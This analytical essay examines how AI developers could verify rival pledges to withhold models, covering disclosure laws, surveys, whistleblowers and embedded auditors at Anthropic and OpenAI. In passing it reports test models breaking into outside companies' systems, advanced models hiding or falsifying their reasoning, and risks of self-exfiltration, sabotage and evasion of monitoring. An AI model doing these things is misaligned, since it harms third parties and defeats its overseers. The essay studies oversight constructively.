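Anthropic's results raise similar problems. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, using an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been an open question for more than 150 years. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model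 had found the results, The Record reported in December 2026 in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

A competitor couldn't tell from the papers' existence whether the model behind them was the one whose full internal deployment Anthropic had delayed. Even if it was, the delay still allowed limited use, and the work was on encryption rather than on making AI more capable. Firm evidence of internal use would therefore not be evidence of a breach.

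A paper's publication date is a poor guide to when the work was done. A company could get a result on the third day of a waiting period and publish it two months later. It also chooses which results to publish, and it already has commercial reasons to keep secret the ones that would embarrass it most, those on how to build better AI.

### What the summer's incidents revealed

In spring and summer 2026, models under test at several companies got into the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents gave rival developers an unusual look at what those companies were running, but the rivals learned of them late and piecemeal.

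OpenAI's case became public first, on July 16, when the victim, Hugging Face, announced that it had caught an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point, the two companies' accounts of the attack differed materially. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts still had long lists of questions. The first question on one list, from the security company Penligent, was which models were involved.

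OpenAI's first statement mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) called the original description vague. A competitor that took "pre-release" literally would have spent a week expecting a powerful new product, and might have hurried its own.

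OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23, found three incidents by the next day, told its testing partner and the victims on July 27, and published on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had been unaware of it for about three months. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

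Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that one of the three models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release. Anthropic called it the latest of the three, so rivals learned that the company had something newer than Mythos 5. When Model 2 appeared in the news two weeks later, rivals could guess that it was the same system, but they could not confirm this from the labels alone.

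Reporters disclosed the next two cases before the companies did. Mann relied on people familiar with the matter for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta then confirmed the incident. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had already been promoting for its coding ability, according to Shepparton News. Competitors learned something about Meta's testing from this, but nothing about a hidden model.

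Google's case took longest to become public. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the testing contractor Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant developers in late July, which means Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after it knew. According to Willison (2026), Google said the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular had also worked on the Anthropic and Meta tests, so it knew things about several competitors that they did not know about each other.

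In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in the journal Science, Thorsten Holz writes that much of what people need to know about frontier AI, including tests of unreleased models, stays inside the companies that produce it. He credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting their incidents, but says that outside those companies "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

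Holz's claim is slightly too strong about discovery. Hugging Face discovered that somebody's AI agent had attacked it, and reporters uncovered the Meta and Google cases. But Hugging Face could not say whose agent it was, and the reporters relied on sources with inside knowledge. Holz seems to be right about verification, since a competitor that doubted OpenAI's account of its prototype had no way to examine it.

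These events were also easier to discover than a broken pledge would be, because each had a victim outside the company with its own logs and a reason to complain. If a developer uses a withheld model to improve its next one, outside organisations have nothing to find.

A count of incidents can also mislead. Anthropic disclosed three because it searched 141,006 test runs for them. A company that searched less thoroughly would have appeared safer. If rivals hold every disclosure against the company that made it, companies will disclose fewer incidents.

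### Staff and leaks

On the day OpenAI revealed its proof, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that could improve itself, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Fortune (2026) quotes another colleague as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

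People who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning are probably sincere. But Coxon named no particular system in his statement, so a rival could not have tied it to any pledge. He and Hubinger also disagreed about how the company was behaving, though both had seen it from inside. To help with verification, an employee would have to name a specific model, date and purpose. Confidentiality agreements discourage that, and employees might say more if the law protected them better. A lack of public critics may only mean that a company has loyal staff or strict contracts.

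Leaks to the press can be more specific, and they are most useful when they force a company to respond. The draft blog post about Mythos was strong evidence because it was Anthropic's own document and Anthropic confirmed the model's existence. Meta and Google also confirmed what reporters had found. Nobody can tell from these cases how likely a leak is, because they exclude the models and incidents that never leaked.

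Mills's November 24 report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

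So many sources make the main claim hard to dismiss, and the published results support it. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. But the sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Employees who want a slowdown have a reason to stress the danger, and a story about a powerful secret model can also impress investors. A rival that read the article would have good reason to believe that both companies had stronger models, but it would not learn which ones they were using for AI research or whether either company had broken a promise.

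Mills also reports a debate, inside the companies and among other researchers, about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It would also leave competitors with less evidence, since a launch gives them a product to test and often a document with dates in it. Without the announcement of Mythos, they might never have learned when Anthropic's staff began to use it.

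## What companies disclose about internal use

To judge whether a competitor is keeping a promise about internal use, a company would need to know whether the model exists, who may use it and for what work, how much they use it, and when they started. Outsiders sometimes learn that a model exists, but the main AI safety laws do not require developers to share the other facts with competitors.

Most of what AI companies publish about internal use is too general for anyone to prove wrong. A more useful disclosure could be very short. For example, to show OpenAI that it was observing its 14-day wait on a new model, Anthropic could state that training ended on January 10, that forty people may run the model until January 24, that they may use it only for listed safety tests, and how many chip-hours those tests have used so far. If any of these statements were false, someone with access to the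 records could prove it, so Anthropic would be taking a risk by making them.

### Fifteen proposed questions

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. It sorts them into four categories and weighs the benefits and risks of answering each kind.

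| Category | Example | How the answer could help a rival | Risk of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing spent on running models inside the company goes to internally deployed ones? | A sudden rise could mean that a withheld model is in heavy use | Reveals research strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | What kinds of task do the models do? | Shows whether they do AI research | Reveals how the company works, including uses its competitors had not thought of |
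| Safety mitigations | Does the company log and monitor what the models do? | Shows whether there are records to check | Details could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, to get past the monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit, and roughly how many staff have access? | Sets out the limits the company claims to keep | Weak rules would embarrass the company |

The list covers every model a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's computing systems, whether or not customers can also use it. Other researchers, including Kwon and Casper in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. The broader definition is better for checking a pledge, because under the narrower one a developer could take a model off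 the list by giving a few customers access while its own researchers kept using it.

Charnock and colleagues are particularly wary of publishing the computing figure, because a company that sees a competitor move more of its chips to internal research may feel it has to do the same. They suggest publishing only a rough or relative figure and giving the details to regulators or to outside assessors bound by confidentiality agreements. If the companies had a pledge, the same figure might reassure a rival, but it would have to cover the withheld model separately, because a company-wide share combines that model with everything else the staff are running.

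Because companies may not want to answer all fifteen questions, the paper picks out four to start with:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the company's training process does a human expert review?

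A company could answer all four questions honestly while breaking a pledge. For example, it might have excellent monitoring on a model that its researchers were not supposed to be using. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave these questions lower priority. That makes sense for finding out whether internal use is safe, but a rival checking a waiting period mainly needs to know when internal use began.

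### What companies volunteer

Developers already publish some information about their internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and reported that the model had made its staff four times as productive on average.

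These statements show that the models were doing work close to AI research. But a competitor can't tell from them how many people "widely" covers or how much computing the models used. The companies also made both statements when they announced the models, by which time a waiting period would probably have ended.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly explains why Anthropic does not disclose more. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival checking a pledge needs compute and training information, which would include how much the company runs a model and perhaps when it finished training it.

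### What companies must tell regulators

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's very similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, and Meta has not. Signatories have had to comply since August 2025, and the European AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

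| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning internal use | Assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and summarise the assessment | The same | Describe how the company has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop other models |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Before the model goes on the EU market, with updates after material changes |
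| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| What the public sees | The company's general framework for managing risk, and a report when it releases a model | The same | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

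The American summaries are about risk, and a company can describe risk without saying much about use. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could conclude that its new model is very unlikely to cause one and submit a summary without a start date, the number of users or a list of projects. The law also requires the company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that it never defines "extensively". It also doesn't specify which changes to a model require a new summary before the next one is due.

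Three months is a long time compared with the periods covered by companies' pledges. Anthropic used Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it, and that whole period could fall between two quarterly summaries. Incident reports are faster, but they would not normally cover a broken pledge, such as an engineer using a withheld model to speed up a training run during a waiting period. California's definition of an incident covers events such as deaths caused by loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

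The EU's reporting duty comes closest to covering what a rival would want to know, because it specifically covers the use of one model to develop another. But Kwon and Casper explain that a company owes the detailed report when it puts a model on the market, and that for internal systems the main document is its general safety framework. The detailed report is therefore due only when the company stops withholding the model from sale, and may never be due for a model that never goes on sale. It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies to internal use. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but exempts those built and used only for scientific research and development.

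Competitors receive neither the state summaries nor the full EU reports. Even if regulators found a way to share confidential findings with them, the regulators would have little to share. The state laws give regulators a summary without the underlying test data and, as Kwon and Casper stress, no independent way to verify it. A regulator also can't reliably find out for itself which internal systems a company has, because knowing what to ask for requires information that only the company can provide.

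### A more demanding report

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into an internal-use report. Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote a common template to satisfy all three sets of rules, and it goes beyond the legal minimum in several places.

Under the proposal, a company reports when it starts using a system internally that is riskier than anything it has released. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to assess. If the new system undermines the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe, the company has 14 days to give the regulator a new one. It also reports every three months even if nothing important has changed, because many small improvements can add up to a large one.

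A rival could learn several things from the contents. The company would briefly describe the work its models had done, including any part they played in approving training runs or allocating computing power. It could compare what it spends on running models for AI research with what it pays its human researchers. It would also report how many people can only send the model requests and how many can retrain it or reach its weights. Maheshwari and colleagues propose putting these counts in a confidential annex, since details about access could help a malicious insider.

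The 14-day reporting deadline is too long for checking a waiting period. If Anthropic started using a new model for research on the first day of its own 14-day wait, the report could arrive on the last day. The parties to a pledge would do better to require notice before internal use begins, or within a day. They could then check the quarterly reports for inconsistencies. For example, if a company had said in January that only its safety team could use a model, and the April report showed that the model had written training code in January, the company would need to explain the discrepancy.

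Maheshwari and colleagues also want a company to explain why it has left out any of the listed evidence. Otherwise, they argue, a regulator can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the company's own assessment. They accept that reports cannot replace technical safeguards, and that a reporting system is only as good as the regulator's ability to assess the reports.

### Asking the companies directly

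The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a survey. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) was published in July and covers nine companies, using evidence up to June 3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral did not, although xAI had taken part in the previous round.

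Three of the survey's questions concern broad internal deployment, which the institute defines as "Many teams within the company have access for normal use." The first is whether safety tests by outsiders were "performed before or after broad internal deployment". In 2026, OpenAI answered that they finished afterwards, as it had in the Future of Life Institute's previous round in late 2025, while another company answered "Before". The Future of Life Institute (2025) had also asked this in July 2025, when the answers included "After" and "Partial", which meant that only the tests for certain dangers had finished before broad internal deployment.

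OpenAI's answer is fairly convincing because it is unflattering. For a rival, it means many OpenAI staff may already be using a model while outsiders are still testing it. The institute responded to OpenAI's answer by advising the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The answer "Before" is harder to rely on, because a company would want people to believe it and the survey provides no way to check it.

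The second question is what level of safety testing a company requires before broad internal deployment. In late 2025, OpenAI answered that models with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. In the 2026 survey it expressed more concern about internal use, writing that even a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical, could remove an obstacle to some internal risks, such as a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. Another company reported formal rules for internal deployment that were less strict than its rules for external deployment.

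The third question asks which safeguards companies require for broad internal use. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, which described an AI system that monitors all its standard internal coding agents. The monitor reads their full conversations, including their reasoning, so OpenAI has at least some of the records that an outside checker would need. The institute's list of options includes logging all internal use and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. That would be long enough to check a 14-day wait. But if a company deleted its logs after 30 days, an evaluator who arrived at the end of a 90-day wait could read logs from only the last third of it.

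The survey also asks whether companies have a written policy of notifying authorities when a model exceeds their own limit for unacceptable risk, "even if the model will not be released". OpenAI had no such policy. Google DeepMind wrote that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Either company could therefore withhold a dangerous model without the authorities learning of it.

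These answers describe each company's usual practice rather than its use of a particular model on a particular date, so none could show that a company had broken a pledge. But the survey, which has repeated the same questions, shows that companies will answer pointed questions about internal use at least some of the time. Competitors could agree on similar questions about a named model and require everyone to answer.

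### Employees who know better

If a company makes a false disclosure, some of its staff will probably know. SB 53 protects California-based employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law and report it to a government agency, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can be a violation, as can a breach of the company's published safety framework. Employees whose job is to assess or manage risk are also protected when they report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has not broken a law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

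The rule about frameworks could be very useful for verification, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, using the model for capability research on day nine would probably violate state law, and an engineer who reported it would have legal protection. If the wait appears only in an essay by the chief executive, an engineer who reports the same use is much less secure.

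Whistleblowers can contradict only the statements they know about, and most staff are unlikely to see the confidential summaries that their company sends to California. Very few people may know how a withheld model is being used, which would make it easy for the company to guess who talked. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so an employee who went straight to a competitor could not count on its protection.

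Contractors have less protection than employees. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill was amended to remove them from its whistleblower provisions. Yet outside contractors often see unreleased models, as the testing company Irregular did before the summer's incidents became public. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's law. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 is broader in one respect, because it bars retaliation for good-faith disclosures without limiting who may receive them. It may therefore protect an employee who talks to the press.

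The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thinks the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. Employees who see that happen may keep quiet.

### What a company can leave out

The central weakness of company disclosure is that the company chooses what to include, so it can mislead a competitor without writing anything false. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that forty safety researchers have access to Model A and that nobody uses it for capability research. The developer leaves out Model B, a copy of Model A with another week of training, which three hundred engineers use all day.

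Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports they propose, and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their statements form a written record that regulators can use against them later. This argument is reasonable for false statements but weaker for omissions, because a regulator who later discovers Model B will find no statement about it in the record.

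Even a company that cooperates with an outside assessment may want to withhold much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is legitimate and consistent with wanting the whole industry to slow down, but the redactions also kept the evidence from the competitors who most needed it.

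METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that something was missing and roughly what it was, which they have no way of knowing with an ordinary company report.

Companies that want to rely on each other's reports could make omissions riskier by asking closed questions, such as "Since January 10, has anyone used this model, or any model trained from its weights, for anything except the listed tests?" The developer in the example would then have to admit to Model B, lie about it or refuse to answer. The companies could treat a refusal as a breach and require a named executive to sign the answers.

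Fines for lying would also need to be large enough to deter it. The California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and a new exemption for false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it gives a lot of leeway to a company whose pledge is vague. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. If a false statement had a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, far less than the value of getting ahead in AI research.

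A fine based on revenue would be a better deterrent. The companies could also agree on other penalties, such as making the offender wait longer to release its next model, or releasing the others from their promises. Releasing the others would expose the offender to renewed competition, but it would also punish everyone else, so the companies should probably reserve it for serious breaches.

Penalties do little unless somebody can discover the lie. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends the disclosure laws that Anthropic supported in 2025, when the risks of AI were less clear, but argues that transparency is no longer enough without mandatory outside testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more cannot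 by itself close the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know. To find Model B, an outsider would have to go into the company and compare its list of models with the records of what its chips were running.

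## Outside auditors working inside the companies

Suppose Anthropic has promised that nobody will use a new model between January 10 and January 24, except for listed safety tests, and OpenAI wants to know whether Anthropic kept its word. An auditor working inside Anthropic could find out, mainly by studying what people and automated systems had done with the model. Most outsiders who work with AI companies test models instead.

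Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outsiders into their offices in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's arrangement probably comes close to what an audit would need to verify that a system is being withheld, and OpenAI's falls well short. The outsiders' published and announced work is about whether the models are safe, not whether a company has kept a pledge.

### How the audit would work

An auditor would need to do six things:

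1. Obtain a list of every model the company has trained since an agreed date, including checkpoints and fine-tuned copies.
2. See which people and automated systems have permission to run each model.
3. Compare the usage logs with the list and the permissions.
4. Interview staff separately.
5. Make some checks without warning.
6. State what the audit did not cover.

The list of models matters most, because a company that wants to cheat will leave off the model it is using. The auditor should therefore build a second list from records that nobody prepared for the audit, such as the history of training jobs and the contents of the storage system. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so an auditor who can search the storage directly should notice a copy. But the auditor would miss a copy at a rented data centre they didn't know about, and finding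 it would take independent records of computing activity.

Permissions can be confusing because automated systems do much of the work inside an AI company, and one account with a name like "data pipeline" may serve hundreds of engineers. The auditor has to find out who can send work through each of these accounts. Permissions also change from day to day, and a list shows only who had access on the day it was made, so the auditor needs the history of changes.

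The logs should show which account ran which model, when, and for how long. The auditor should look for gaps in them and keep a copy that the company's staff can't edit.

Even an honest company can search its own logs badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search for break-ins by its models found three but missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth break-in from January, in August and only because they were assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found nothing else as serious. An auditor who had relied on the July search would have reported the wrong number of incidents. The episode also supports the case for audits, since Anthropic found its mistake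 while preparing to show its records to someone else.

Interviews can help the auditor decide which logs to read. The auditor should choose whom to interview, include junior staff, and ask narrow questions such as "Which model wrote this code on January 19?" If two people give different answers about the same piece of work, the auditor can check the records for that day. Staff will speak more freely if their managers can't work out who said what, so the auditor should also interview plenty of people who probably know nothing. There is some precedent for such interviews. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

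Auditors can see some evidence, such as what is on an engineer's screen, only in person. Suppose engineers misuse a model on three of the 14 days, and the auditor can catch them only by being there. Two visits on randomly chosen days have about a 40% chance of catching them at least once, and five visits have a 77% chance. If the company knows about the visits in advance, the chance is close to zero, because staff can stop for the day. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement on nuclear safeguards, inspectors already at a site can ask to enter another building there on two hours' notice.

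Finally, the auditor has to describe the limits of the check. For example, the auditor might report reading the logs from four computing clusters but not from a fifth, and that two of the thirty people invited to interviews declined. A rival could then decide how much to worry about the unread logs.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

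Anthropic gives its other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish. It is also in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR's team could probably carry out most of the audit described above. Employees can look things up in internal tools, read documents and talk to colleagues, and people who work in the building every day don't have to announce a visit. Anthropic also has records for the team to read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail how the company monitors internal use of its models.

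But companies often restrict their most sensitive projects to a small group of employees, and a withheld model is likely to be one of those projects. If METR's staff had the access of an average engineer, they might not be able to see the model. For an audit of a pledge, the agreement should let them see everything that the people who administer the permissions can see.

### OpenAI's four assessors

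OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works on an agreed question:

- **Apollo Research**, a lab that studies whether models scheme against their developers, has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
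- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

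Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI. They may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can request redactions. Transluce can appeal decisions to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

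The terms do not allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, and a model that a company has promised not to release is usually internal-only. This would make an audit of a withheld model useless to competitors, who would not learn of any problem it found. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, would still learn of the problem because it receives the full, unredacted findings.

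*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had been using a withheld model, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, or a log or other record, before publishing the claim. That is a reasonable standard for an accusation, as long as Apollo has access to the logs. Apollo can also say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would be of great interest to a rival. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

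OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September already included time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. But if a company has broken its pledge by using a withheld model for research, a delay only gives it longer to benefit from the breach before its rivals can respond.

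Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-like access, but many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, since nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but he thinks OpenAI may be retreating from a much stronger commitment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

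Transluce and OpenAI do intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. At present, though, the two companies' arrangements differ a lot in how far they would support an audit of a pledge:

| What the auditor must do | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| List all trained models | Probably possible with internal tools and documents | Not part of the announced work; assessors see selected models |
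| See who may run each model | Possible only if METR can read the permission records | Not part of the announced work |
| Compare usage logs | Probably possible | Partly: Apollo studies internal use, and METR sees monitoring records for one training run |
| Interview staff | Possible | Possible, but Apollo can't publish what it hears without confirmation or other evidence |
| Check without warning | Practical, because the team works on site | Hard, because OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
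| State what the audit didn't cover | Allowed | Allowed for Apollo and Transluce |

### One evaluator in both companies

METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be an obvious candidate to check a pledge between them. It has also examined several competitors at once, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies then approved which confidential facts could go into the public report.

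That exercise suits a pledge better than tests tied to a product launch do, because METR assessed whole companies and designed the process to be repeated regularly. But the participants provided the models, so if one had kept back its best model, METR would have needed another way to find it.

METR's role at Anthropic appears better suited to checking a pledge than its role at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a commitment, so by Amodei's description METR could check it. At OpenAI, METR will study how a model behaved during training and how well the monitors work. It could do both perfectly without learning whether OpenAI's researchers had used a model they had promised not to use.

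Apollo will look at internal use, so it might find such a breach by accident. But it is looking for misconduct by models, and a model that helps with forbidden research when told to is behaving well by that standard.

If the companies wanted METR to check mutual restraint, they could amend both agreements so that METR also checks whether anyone used the named model outside the permitted tests during the stated period. METR would need each company's permission to share the answer with the other, since its clients' information is confidential.

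An evaluator that holds several competitors' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and spent a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. One remedy is to keep the evidence at the company. OpenAI has its assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, and an auditor of a pledge could likewise read the logs on site and take away only the conclusion.

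Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or falsified, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to a pledge that lasts until a model is "safe", but a much weaker one to a promise that nobody will run a named model for 14 days, because an auditor can disprove that promise with a single log entry showing that the model ran.

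### The White House Accord

More companies are about to get outside auditors. On September 29, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page accord calls for companies to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team and an independent outsider each check that the monitoring works, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this.

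The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31. The White House said they will also "aim to" hold the first board review by January 31, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

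A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The commitments also don't specify how much the auditors may see, whether they may publish, or whether a consulting firm that earns most of its income from the company counts as independent. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

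Under the accord, auditors judge whether safety controls work, so a company could pass the audit while breaking a pledge to withhold a system. OpenAI's four assessments don't cover such a pledge either. OpenAI presents them as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

The accord could still be useful to companies that want to check each other. By January, all six should have an outside auditor under contract and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. At one of those meetings, they could agree on a list of records that every auditor may read, starting with an inventory of models.

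### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the best public evidence of what an outsider can learn from a company's confidential account of itself. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 15, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Its argument relied on claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that training was very unlikely to have made one severely misaligned without anybody noticing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if one was.

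Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. They started it before Anthropic granted METR employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion after Anthropic read the draft.

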